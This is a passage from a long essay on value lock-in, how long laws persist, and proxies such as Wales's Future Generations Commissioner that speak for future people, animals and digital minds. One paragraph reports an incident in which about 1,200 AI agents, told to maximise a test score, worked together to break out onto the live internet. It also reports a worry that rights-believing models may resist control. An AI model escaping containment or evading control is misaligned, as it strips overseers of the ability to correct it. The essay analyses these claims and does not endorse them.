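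Forethought estimates that the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, as well as to other galaxies. If so, a lack of energy will not delay a rush for space. The estimate does not show that the machines on board would work after they arrived.

Ownership of a distant star system matters for moral patients who cannot vote because the owner might also make the laws there. A group that settled such a system could run battery farms or millions of suffering digital minds, and if territory were easier to defend than to attack, it would be very hard for anyone else to intervene. A balance of power between many such groups would prevent a world dictatorship, but it would not protect the animals or digital minds inside each territory.

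### Why most regimes have not lasted

Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union sixty-nine. Rivals, rebellions, bad harvests and foolish heirs have brought down nearly every regime that hoped to last forever, so it is natural to expect future ones to fall too. Some people conclude that the effects of anything we do, short of causing human extinction, will eventually disappear.

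Forethought replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. Past change had causes such as death, new inventions and conquest, which technology might remove. Suppression has also sometimes worked without advanced technology. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

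Forethought also argues that people who worry about AI taking over from humanity are already comparing two civilisations over the very long term, because they usually assume that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. It is hard to see why they can make this comparison but can't say whether a democracy or a dictatorship would leave a better future.

These replies suggest that lock-in is possible, but a regime that lasted 10,000 years would have to block every cause of change at once. It would need to have no rivals able to hurt it, and its machines would have to interpret old instructions sensibly in unforeseen situations. A single serious error might end it. Forethought is not confident that the necessary events will occur. It estimates that uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, measured as variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly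 for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is one author's judgement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over such long periods.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that no lock-in would last forever, because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is little comfort, since a billion years of battery farming would still be very bad. More troublingly, Hanson notes that MacAskill, fearing that cultures which entrench themselves will crowd out the rest, wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could itself lock values in.

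### What happens after a close vote

There is much better evidence about how long ordinary laws last. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900, to see whether the result of a vote still made a difference decades later. He used a regression discontinuity design, which in effect compares measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the result itself. Comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive.

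Passing a referendum made the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later. Persistence was similar for laws passed by Congress and state legislatures and for referendums abroad.

The effect arises because measures that pass tend to stay in force and measures that fail tend not to pass later. Popular proposals, however, often do return. For policies with more than 55% support, Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect after 100 years is about a quarter smaller, because many of them would have passed eventually anyway. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (2023), Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz found that places where a local land conservation referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed.

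None of these policies was locked in, since voters or legislators could have changed them. Most of them probably survived because few people thought about them again. Consistent with this, Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people and when they had received more news coverage. This is worrying for hens and digital minds, because laws about their treatment may affect few voters directly and seldom make the news. A law that classes digital minds as property might last for a century even if nobody defends it.

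### Error and correction over 10,000 years

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the chance of correction could matter. Suppose the assembly must choose between two ways of treating digital workers, one of which is gravely wrong, and the choice will matter for 10,000 years. A majority picks the wrong one with probability 0.6, but voters then have a 5% chance each decade of permanently correcting the mistake. A small group picks the wrong one with probability only 0.3, but never corrects itself.

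If a mistake has a 5% chance of ending each decade, it lasts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 decades on average, or 200 years, which is 2% of the period. The majority makes the mistake 60% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% of the period. The small group makes the mistake 30% of the time, but the mistake then lasts for the whole period, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 100% = 30%, or 25 times the majority's. If the majority's choice is also irreversible, its expected loss is 60%, twice the small group's.

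| Who decides | Chance of error | Chance of correction | Expected share of the period lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.6 | 5% per decade | 1.2% |
| Small group | 0.3 | None | 30% |
| Majority | 0.6 | None | 60% |
| Small group | 0.3 | 2.5% per decade | 1.2% |
| Majority | 0.6 | 5% per decade, but a 10% risk that the choice is irreversible | 7.1% |
| Majority | 0.6 | 5% per decade, with a 2% chance per decade of making the mistake again | 29% |

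Democracy's advantage in this model comes entirely from its ability to reverse mistakes. A small group errs half as often as the majority, so it would do exactly as well if it could correct itself half as fast. The majority does better than a group that never corrects itself as long as the majority's chance of correcting itself stays above about 0.16% per decade.

Even a 10% chance that the majority's choice turns out to be permanent raises its expected loss from 1.2% to 7.1%, and most of that loss comes from the cases where the choice is permanent. When the chance is about 49%, the majority's expected loss equals the small group's. A majority that cares about its own mistakes therefore has a strong reason to find out which of its decisions it could not reverse.

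The case for guardians is therefore strongest when a choice will be permanent whoever makes it, such as whether to launch spacecraft that nobody can recall. In the model, the small group does better on such choices, by 30% to 60%. But this result assumes that the group is twice as reliable, which is hard to accept given the doubts about experts' competence. It also assumes that somebody has to choose now, when it might be possible to wait.

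The model leaves out several things that could change the result, including that real majorities can undo good laws as well as bad ones. If a majority that is right has a 2% chance each decade of going wrong again, it loses about 29% of the period to error, which removes nearly all its advantage over the small group. Defenders of democracy therefore need to believe that voters learn, not just that they change their minds. The end of slavery is an encouraging example, although legal slavery returned to French colonies in 1802, eight years after France abolished it.

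The small group's rule might not last, either. If rivals or its own errors had a 1% chance per decade of ending it, and its successors put things right, only 3% of the period would be lost. People who think lock-in is nearly impossible should therefore fear guardians less, but also expect less from them, because whatever the guardians got right could disappear too.

Somebody usually has to campaign for a mistake to be corrected, so a 5% chance of correction per decade may be too high an estimate for hens and digital workers, which may be unable to protest. The chance may also change over time. At a steady 5%, about 90% of mistakes would survive 20 years and 60% would survive a century. Freitas-Groff's effect remained above 40 points after 100 years. If most changes come early, a bad law that survives its first few decades may be much harder to remove than the model implies.

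The model also counts years without showing how many beings live through them. American farmers keep about 300 million laying hens at a time, each for less than two years, so 200 years of a bad law would cover at least 30 billion hens in one country. Repealing the law would not help the hens that had already died.

Finally, the model leaves out the wrong of denying people an equal say. Someone who thinks the process matters in its own right could prefer the majority even where it does somewhat worse. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also sets aside whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good result. His case for caution is instead that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

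### Companies that decide for their models

The companies that train AI systems are small groups that no electorate appointed, and they already make decisions about possible moral patients. They choose what values the systems have, what the systems say about themselves and how people may treat them.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, is a small but clear example. Among other changes, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a rule about abusive behaviour towards them, in force from 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and reports the company's assurance that it covers only extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction and model testing remain allowed. According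 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), Claude may end extreme conversations in some of the company's products.

The rule resembles many animal cruelty laws, which punish people who torment an animal for no reason but exempt normal farming. A company that sells a model's work, as OpenMind sells Emma's, has a conflict of interest when it decides what the model is owed.

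The document behind the policy probably matters more. Anthropic trains Claude on a text it calls a constitution, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic writes that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient but thinks the issue is "live enough to warrant caution".

In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), argues that this is a dangerous mistake. He thinks that AI systems feel nothing, and that consciousness very likely belongs only to living things. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, and people then treat that uncertainty as a sign that Claude might have an inner life. Above all, he fears that a system trained to think it may have rights will act as though it is entitled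 to them, and that humans may be unable to control it.

The charge of circularity is right about Claude's own statements, which are poor evidence because Anthropic shaped them. But a model that a company had trained to deny having feelings would give equally poor evidence, so the point does not favour either answer. Anthropic could also have other reasons to be uncertain, since the science of consciousness is unsettled, as Suleyman himself accepts.

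His argument about control deserves more weight, because losing control of a very capable system might be irreversible. He supports it with an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to get the highest score they could on a test, worked together to break out onto the live internet. He asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had also believed they had rights. But the agents evaded control without that belief, so the incident shows that control is already difficult and doesn't show how much difference the belief would make.

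Each side fears a mistake that the other side's policy could make hard to reverse. If Suleyman is right, caution about the models' welfare might contribute to humans losing control over AI. If he is wrong about consciousness, companies could create enormous numbers of suffering minds and train them never to complain, so the error might go unnoticed.

Suleyman asks for urgent public debate and for shared norms about how companies write and use training documents. This is reasonable, but his own company has not waited for that debate. *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft would not adopt measures like Anthropic's, and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his position. Microsoft and Anthropic have given opposite answers to a question about who counts morally without the public choosing either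 one.

These companies are still far from being a council of nine. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, customers can go elsewhere, and a legislature could require protections for digital minds or forbid them, so for now the companies' mistakes can be corrected. This could change if AI systems come to enforce laws in the way Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, or to train their own successors. The people who write a company's training documents would then be drafting part of a constitution, and a legislature that wanted a say in it would have to act before those systems were in charge.

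## Commissioners, ombudsmen and advisory committees

Several legislatures have appointed commissioners, ombudsmen or committees to speak for beings who have no vote. These appointees investigate, advise and object, and a few can go to court, but elected politicians still decide what the law says, so the arrangement takes very little power from voters.

| Body | Who appoints it | Strongest power | How it ended, or could end |
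|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Speaker of parliament | Demand information and ask for time to comment on a bill | Parliament left the post empty in 2006 and abolished it in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Parliament, by two-thirds | Investigate complaints and go to court | Parliament demoted it to a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament, from its own members | Reply to the government's report on the future | Parliament could change its own rules |
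| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Welsh ministers | Carry out reviews that public bodies must answer | The Welsh Parliament could amend the law |
| Zurich's animal lawyer | Cantonal government | Take part in cruelty cases and appeal | The canton abolished it in 2010 |
| Austria's animal protection ombudsmen | The nine state governments | Take part in animal welfare cases and appeal | The federal parliament could amend the law |
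| UK Animal Sentience Committee | Environment secretary | Require a written reply within three months | Parliament could repeal the law |

### Israel and Hungary

Israel's only commissioner for future generations was a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, who took office in 2001. He could comment on bills in a dozen fields and ask a parliamentary committee to wait while he prepared his comments. He had no veto, but a delay can defeat a bill that must pass before a deadline, so ministers had reason to bargain with him. Much of what we know about his achievements comes from his own account. Members of parliament complained about the cost of the office and about an outsider interfering in their work, and they did not replace him when his term ended.

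In evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, two researchers blamed the commission's end on its considerable powers. Drawing on Israel and Hungary, John and MacAskill similarly think that institutions with a veto or a similarly decisive power are still too partisan to survive an election cycle.

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate citizens' complaints, demand documents and take cases to court. In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made Fülöp's post a deputy position with fewer independent powers. The merger also affected the ombudsman for minorities, so it is weak evidence that the government specifically wanted to weaken the representation of future generations.

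The deputy has kept some influence. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The court did so partly to protect later generations' water, and the deputy had sent it an opinion against the law. But the president had brought the case, and the court might have ruled the same way without the opinion.

### Bodies that only advise

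Finland's Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, has seventeen members of parliament. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee replies. The committee also chooses its own subjects, often new technologies, but it rarely handles bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio have argued that having so little legislative work helps members work across party lines but also limits their influence on what parliament passes. The committee has lasted more than thirty years, perhaps because it does not obstruct the work of government or parliament.

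Bodies that only give advice can still be abolished. John and MacAskill describe the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. The office had no power to delay bills, but Congress abolished it anyway. The survey measures only staff opinion. The savings are closer to a measured effect, although it is unclear how much of them was due to the office.

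### Wales after ten years

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 gives Welsh public bodies seven goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. It requires them to meet present needs without compromising the needs of future generations, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner to encourage them. Derek Walker, who now holds the post, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that his is "the weakest type of Commissioner role". Other Welsh commissioners have more power. The Welsh Language Commissioner, for example, can enforce legal standards.

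His strongest tool is a review under section 20 of the Act. A public body must take part, supply evidence and respond to his recommendations, but it need not follow them. When the committee reported in March 2026, commissioners had used this power only twice, both times under Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, said it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough. Walker's website now lists another review, of Project Ynni (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Section 20 Review*, 2026).

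A small budget also limits the office. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the Commissioner has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Ministers set this budget, so the Commissioner's funding depends on the government he is supposed to criticise. A change in accounting rules has also stopped Walker from saving money for reviews the way his predecessor did.

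The committee found good practice in some places but no change across the whole system. Audit Wales, which checks public spending, reached the same view in 2025. The Auditor General wrote that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Audit Wales also found that some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. Walker himself says Wales is not on track to meet the seven goals. Nearly 350 members of the public took part in the committee's inquiry, and most knew little about the Act. Many of them said that officials ignored their views, which is discouraging for future generations, who cannot complain to officials at all.

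Nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, though campaigners have tried to use it against planning permission for fast food outlets. Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, called the lack of legally enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice". Her government also rejected Walker's request to set aside money for preventing problems, and a looser proposal from the Auditor General. The committee wants a future government to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges. It also suggests that the Welsh Parliament, the Senedd, should appoint and fund the office, rather than ministers.

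The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales gives a more favourable account of its own record. Its *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 local public service partnerships are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with only half before the office's 2025 report. This figure is useful because it can be checked, but it doesn't show that the office caused the increase or that any town has better flood defences.

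The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026: A Year of Impact* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks the readers for her clean air and says that Wales is "top of the world". The foreword illustrates Santos Campos's worry that spokesmen could attribute any view to future people, because the office invented a future person who approves of its work.

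### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the Welsh system is a plan to relieve congestion on the M4 by building 23 kilometres of six-lane motorway south of Newport. Welsh ministers published draft orders for it in March 2016. The road would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe recalled raising serious concerns that the plan was a "short-term, 20th century solution" (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

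A public inquiry sat for 83 days between February 2017 and March 2018, and the inspector recommended building the road. He called the case for it "compelling", according to the BBC's *M4 relief road*. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* explains that the First Minister, Carwyn Jones, was expected to decide before he stepped down in December 2018. But the government needed more legal advice, so the decision fell to his successor, Mark Drakeford.

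In April 2019 the cabinet decided that it could not afford the road. In June, Drakeford (2019) refused permission for it in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*. He reasoned that without funding, nobody would build the road in the foreseeable future, so the government could not justify forcing people to sell their land for it. He would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Gwent Levels and their wildlife.

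Howe welcomed the decision and said she was pleased that the government had considered future generations. It is hard to tell how much she influenced it. Drakeford lists the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires it to set, among the things he took into account. But he does not mention Howe when he explains his two reasons, and the cabinet had already refused the money. Her objections may have made the road easier to cancel, or the cost alone may have been enough. Several witnesses told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that it is difficult to prove that the Act caused any particular decision.

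The argument returned in 2026, under a new Plaid Cymru government. On 6 October, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", according to *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026). Within days the government announced an 18-month study of road schemes that could include a new motorway. *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) points out that an earlier official review had left out tolls and road charges because the government was not pursuing them.

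The government has ruled out the original route for the M4 relief road, according to *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026). But Labour, which cancelled the road when it was in power, now wants an amended version. *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road* (Groves, 2026) reports that the party put a motion to the Senedd on 21 October calling its successors' plans inadequate.

The Commissioner can object each time the road is proposed, but he cannot settle the question. This keeps the choice with voters, as Thompson's trustees would want, but it protects the wetland less well. Politicians can revive a cancelled road, but they could not easily restore a marsh after building a motorway across it, so the road's opponents have to defeat every proposal.

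### Posterity impact assessments

Wales relies mainly on a commissioner to raise the interests of future people. Another approach is the posterity impact assessment, which would make governments publish the long-run effects of their own proposals. John and MacAskill would require one for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual horizon of two to four years. The model is the environmental impact assessment, which many governments already require before projects such as roads and dams.

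John and MacAskill cite a bill that John Bird introduced in the House of Lords, which did not become law. It would have required a public body changing its spending or policy to assess the likely effects on future generations over at least 25 years, or explain why it didn't need to. John and MacAskill would set no end date for the effects considered, and would count a harm equally whenever it happened. If a government instead gave harms 1% less weight for each year of delay, a death 200 years from now would count for about a seventh as much as a death today.

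The assessment could affect decisions through "soft" liability, which is the embarrassment to a government of publishing an unfavourable forecast for its own bill. "Hard" liability would add a formal penalty, such as having to buy insurance against the expected damage. If an assessment found a 10% chance that a waste store would need a £2 billion clean-up in 2080, the expected cost would be £200 million, and the insurance would cost roughly that much before allowing for interest. A finance minister would find that hard to ignore. John and MacAskill suggest that legislators should pay the premium, but few could afford £200 million, so taxpayers would presumably bear the cost.

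Under Bird's bill, the body that wants the policy would also make the forecast. John and MacAskill expect opposition parties to find the flaws. That may work for a waste store, which has local opponents, but seems less likely to work for a policy that both main parties support.

An assessment also can't make a government care about a harm, though it can stop the government from claiming ignorance of it. In the Newport road case, the inspector and the First Minister both had a detailed environmental statement, but they reached opposite conclusions because they gave the wetland different weights.

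John and MacAskill also suggest letting a minority of legislators demand an assessment. Even a small party could then force the government to study a bill's effects, though it couldn't block the bill. An opposition could waste time by demanding assessments for everything, so the rule would probably need a limit.

### Promises from the UN and the EU

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside the wider Pact for the Future. They promised to take future generations into account in their decisions and took note of a proposal for a special UN envoy. The declaration is not legally binding, and as of 2026 governments have not yet had to account for their promises. The General Assembly plans to review progress in its session that opens in September 2028.

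Glenn Micallef has been the European Union's commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport since December 2024. He belongs to the EU's executive, so he is not an independent watchdog like Walker. His main task on intergenerational fairness is a strategy, which the Commission planned for 2026 after consulting a panel of 150 citizens. Such a strategy can announce new laws but is not itself a law. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaigning organisation, wrote in April that the subject was climbing the EU's agenda. That describes how much politicians talk about future generations, and the Welsh experience suggests that such talk is a poor guide to how they spend money.

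### Speaking for animals

In 2010 a senator from the Dutch Party for the Animals asked the prime minister, Mark Rutte, whether a planned force of 500 animal police would deal with factory farms or only with pets. The senator complained that the government was also cutting €19 million from agencies that enforced the rules on farms. Rutte replied, "I am prime minister of all animals." Vink uses the joke to ask what it would mean to include animals in democratic institutions. She argues that institutions should oblige officials to consider animals' interests, so that this doesn't depend entirely on human goodwill, and should treat those interests as separate from human ones.

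From 1992 the canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in criminal cruelty cases. The lawyer could read the files, question witnesses and appeal if a sentence was too light. In 2010 the last holder of the post, Antoine Goetschel, lost a widely reported case against an angler who had taken about ten minutes to land a large pike.

A few weeks later Switzerland voted on whether every canton should have an animal lawyer. About 70% voted no, and the proposal lost in every canton, including Zurich, which abolished its own animal lawyer at the end of the year. Zurich's veterinary office took over the right to take part in cases. According to the Swiss animal law foundation Tier im Recht, cantons with special arrangements for enforcing animal law, such as Zurich, have tended to prosecute more cases. This is some evidence that such bodies have an effect, but the foundation campaigns for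 them, and cantons that care more about animals may be more likely to set them up.

Since 2005, each of Austria's nine states has had a similar office, an animal protection ombudsman whom the state government appoints for five years and cannot instruct. The ombudsman can see the file in an animal welfare case, take part as a party and appeal. But if the law allows a farmer to keep hens in a crowded barn, the ombudsman cannot win a case for the hens by showing that they suffer.

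The UK's Animal Sentience Committee reviews policy rather than individual cases. Under a 2022 law, it reports on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to how a policy might harm animals' welfare. The minister must reply to Parliament within three months but need not change the policy. A trade department could concede that cheaper egg imports will mean more caged hens and approve them anyway. The number of replies would be a poor measure of the committee's effect, since a minister can answer every report on time without changing any policy. By Vink's standard, the law ensures that animals' interests are heard but still leaves the outcome to human goodwill.

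### No office for digital minds

No state appears to have a commissioner, ombudsman or advisory committee with a duty to speak for digital minds. Some AI companies employ researchers to study the welfare of their models, but those researchers would need to criticise their own employers. Existing public bodies would need new laws before they could represent digital minds. British ministers, for example, can extend the Sentience Act to more invertebrates but not to software.

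A legislature could create such an office without deciding that any AI system is conscious or making one a legal person. The office would need more access than the Animal Sentience Committee has, because what a digital mind says about itself is poor evidence. To find out how OpenMind treats Emma, an inspector would have to see which beliefs the company deleted during her training, and the company would probably call that information a trade secret.

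### Do effective offices get cut back?

These cases suggest that governments ignore weak bodies and that majorities cut back strong ones that get in their way. There are eight cases, including the US technology office. Four of the bodies could delay a bill or take part in court cases, and legislatures abolished or demoted three of them. The other four could only report and advise, and legislatures abolished only one, the US office. This fits the pattern, but eight cases are very few. If strength made no difference and legislatures had picked four of the eight bodies at random, they would have picked at least three of the strong ones about a quarter of the time.

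Most of the cuts also have other explanations. Hungary was reorganising all its ombudsmen, and Zurich's veterinary office kept part of the animal lawyer's role. Israel's commissioner could delay bills, but there is little independent evidence about how much policy he changed, so his case cannot show that legislatures punish success and may show only that they dislike interference.

An office's survival may depend as much on whom it serves as on its powers. The Welsh Language Commissioner has enforcement powers, but the Welsh Government still proposed abolishing the post in 2017. It dropped the plan in 2019 after language campaigners objected. Hens and people born in 2300 cannot vote, write to newspapers or march to defend an office that represents them, as Welsh speakers can, so such an office depends on living humans who care about them.

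Austria's ombudsmen may have survived because they enforce rules parliament has already adopted, usually against particular owners and local authorities, and so do not threaten the majority's own policies. They help a dog whose owner is breaking the law, but the worst neglect of animals and future people is often legal.

John and MacAskill conclude that reformers should start with modest bodies and build support for stronger ones. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee also prefers gradual change, fearing that too much enforcement would damage the Commissioner's relations with the bodies he advises. Gradual change is sensible where mistakes can be corrected later. The assembly drafting the settlement charter has less time. It could appoint a commissioner for the hens and the digital workers, and the commissioner might persuade it to change the clause that classes them as property.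 But once the ships had left, a settlement could keep the clause in force even if the commissioner criticised it every year.

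## Reserved votes, vetoes and entrenched rights

A majority can ignore a proxy who only advises, if it is willing to be embarrassed. Several theorists would therefore give proxies binding powers: votes in the legislature, a veto, or rights that a judge can enforce. Animals and future people would then depend less on the majority's goodwill and more on the proxy's judgement.

### Seats in the legislature

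In 1996 Andrew Dobson proposed that parliaments reserve some seats for representatives of future generations. These representatives would introduce bills and vote like other members. Only the "environmental sustainability lobby", meaning environmental groups and their members, could stand for these seats or vote to fill them. Dobson assumes that this electorate cares about future people and will punish representatives who neglect them. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, agrees that the threat of punishment gives these representatives an incentive ordinary politicians lack.

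Environmentalists would have two votes each while everyone else had one. Dobson suggests that they could give up their ordinary vote in exchange, but this would not make their influence equal to that of other voters. Suppose the lobby is 1% of the electorate and fills 10% of the seats. Each environmentalist then has about eleven times as much influence over the make-up of parliament as any other voter (10 ÷ 1, compared with 90 ÷ 99). An oil company might well pay its staff to join the lobby to gain that extra influence. The advantage disappears only if the lobby's share of the seats matches its share of the voters, and a green party can already win a proportionate share of seats under proportional representation.

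Ekeli also objects that people other than environmentalists care about posterity, and that environmentalists have no special insight into public debt or pensions. In 2005 he proposed giving every citizen a second vote for the reserved seats, which new parties devoted to future generations would contest. This is fairer, but he concedes that voters might not think much about future generations when casting their second vote.

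In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), Alasdair Cochrane argues for dedicated animal representatives, whose sole job would be to bring animals' interests into a legislature's debates and decisions. Anthropocene's *In a democracy, should nature have a vote?* (2018) describes a proposal by Adrian Treves and two colleagues for trustees who would vote on behalf of nonhumans and future people in every decision that affects them. Treves and his colleagues cite Rwanda, whose constitution reserves seats for historically disadvantaged groups. Unlike members of those groups, animals cannot fill reserved seats themselves, so someone would have to choose the humans who sit for them.

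A few reserved seats matter mainly when the other members are closely divided. If hens' proxies hold ten seats out of 100, a coalition with 51 ordinary members can ignore them, but one with 46 has to bargain. Ekeli notes that special representatives could trade their votes on minor issues for support on vital ones. A proxy might then cast the deciding vote on income tax in return for bigger cages, and taxpayers could fairly complain that nobody chose her to set their taxes. Limiting her vote to laws that affect hens would help, but the limit would be hard to define because even a tax on grain affects hens.

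### A chamber for future generations

John and MacAskill tentatively propose something stronger, an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Either house could propose a bill, but both would have to pass it, so the upper house could block any law but could not pass one alone. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, some of them from a pool of experts. A constitution protecting the basic rights of present and future people would limit both houses.

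In an earlier design by Tine Stein, parliament would choose the members of an "ecological council" that could delay harmful bills. Members would serve a single nine-year term so that they need not worry about re-election. Ekeli (2009) replies in *Constitutional Experiments* that parties would fill the council with their own supporters, and would try harder to do so the more power it had. Choosing members by lottery avoids this problem.

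But a lottery does not give anyone a reason to work for people who will live in 2300. Jess Riedel, the physicist who wrote about lock-in, questioned John and MacAskill's proposals on this point, asking what besides an instruction would lead a similar body of randomly chosen citizens to benefit future people. He also asked how research institutes would resist capture by short-term interests, and whether people would use posterity impact assessments to stall projects for selfish reasons. John replied that the lottery frees citizens from elections, donors and party loyalty. It is not supposed to make them care more about future people, because he thinks most already care somewhat.

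The experiments with shared pools of money partly support this reply, since most players did want to leave something behind. The worry about capture is harder to dismiss for an upper house, because a company that wants to stop a law gains far more by winning over a chamber that can veto it than by winning over a research institute.

John and MacAskill suggest that the upper house agree measurable long-term targets with an independent body, and that its members' pensions depend on the results several decades later. A member who served in 2030 might not learn the size of her pension until 2065. This would reward her for thinking 35 years ahead, which is much better than four years, but 2065 is still well short of 2300.

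To reach further into the future, they suggest that the chamber sitting in 2065 could set the pensions of its predecessors, knowing that a chamber in 2100 would judge its choice, and so on. This chain of judgments can pass on a concern for the distant future but does not create one, because each chamber needs only to guess what the next will reward. If every chamber expects its successor to admire grand monuments, each has a reason to build them.

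Wolfe, in *The Shadows of Future Generations*, criticises separate legislators for posterity and would instead tie ordinary legislators' pensions to a new market that prices the effects of their decisions on later generations. The price would have a similar problem, because traders care about what the next buyer will pay rather than the effects themselves. John returned to incentives in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, which proposes an assembly with explicit rewards for serving future people. None of these schemes would work as well for animals such as hens, which will never be able to decide legislators' pensions or rewards.

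### A minority's right to delay

Ekeli would leave elections as they are but give a minority of legislators new powers. If at least a third of legislators believe that a bill could seriously harm future generations, they may postpone its final passage until after the next election or demand a referendum, held between one and two years later.

The minority must present a plausible case that the bill is dangerous, and the bill's supporters must then answer it. If they dispute it, perhaps a tenth of the legislators could take the matter to a constitutional court, which could reject a weak or cynical demand for delay. After the delay, an ordinary majority decides.

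Ekeli hopes that the extra time will produce better information and more debate, and that majorities will soften their bills to avoid the wait. He acknowledges that a parliament would never use the rule if more than two-thirds of its members were short-sighted, and that opponents of a bill might invoke posterity insincerely. Even sincere legislators may disagree about what posterity needs. Some might support nuclear power because it limits climate change, while others try to delay it because of the waste.

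Finland had a similar rule for most of the twentieth century. Mattila (1997), in *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority*, explains that a third of all members could delay a bill, without having to mention future generations, and that parliament abolished the rule in 1992. Mattila found that the abolition increased the voting power of big parties relative to small ones. This suggests that a right to delay helps whoever can assemble a third of the members, whatever they care about. Finland's experience also shows that a country can have such a rule for decades and remain a democracy.

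With elections every four years, the delay would average two years, which could be serious for a bill dealing with a pandemic. The rule is also poorly suited to improving existing conditions, since it would let a third of the legislators hold up a law that made barns worse but not change the barns that already exist.

### Extra votes for parents and the young

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents cast votes on behalf of their children. The German parliament rejected versions of the idea in 2003 and 2008. Reiko Aoki and Rhema Vaithianathan calculated that in Japan the proposal would raise parents' share of the vote from 24% to 37% and cut the share of people over 55 from 43% to 35%. Many of the people they surveyed said they would cast a child's vote differently from their own, so the extra votes might not simply duplicate the parents' votes.

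Another option is to give more weight to the votes of young adults, who will live with the results for longer. *Institutions for Future Generations*, an online forum post, notes that William MacAskill has advocated this. In one version of his proposal, the vote of someone under 28 would count six times as much as the vote of someone over 67.

Giving younger people heavier votes seems unfair to the old. In the volume Bowman edited, Axel Gosseries considers judging fairness over whole lives instead. People who live equally long under the same rule would each have heavier votes when young and lighter ones later. But voters who were already old when the rule began would get only the lighter votes. Gosseries thinks the main arguments for such weights face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections, though he points out that unequal weights are common. For example, each Maltese member of the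 European Parliament represents about 80,000 inhabitants, while each German member represents more than 850,000.

Either reform would lengthen voters' horizons only modestly. A woman of twenty might live another seventy years, so her self-interest extends only to the 2090s. Neither reform does anything directly for animals. Jon Elster adds the practical objection that the voters who would block policies that help the young would presumably also block Demeny voting, which is meant to bring those policies about.

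### Rights that a court can enforce

A constitution can also give future people or nature protections that a majority must respect. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the intergovernmental democracy organisation International IDEA, describes three kinds. Some clauses protect the environment, a few by giving nature rights. Others limit public debt or set money aside for later generations, and a growing number deal with climate change. Such clauses let citizens challenge harmful policies in court.

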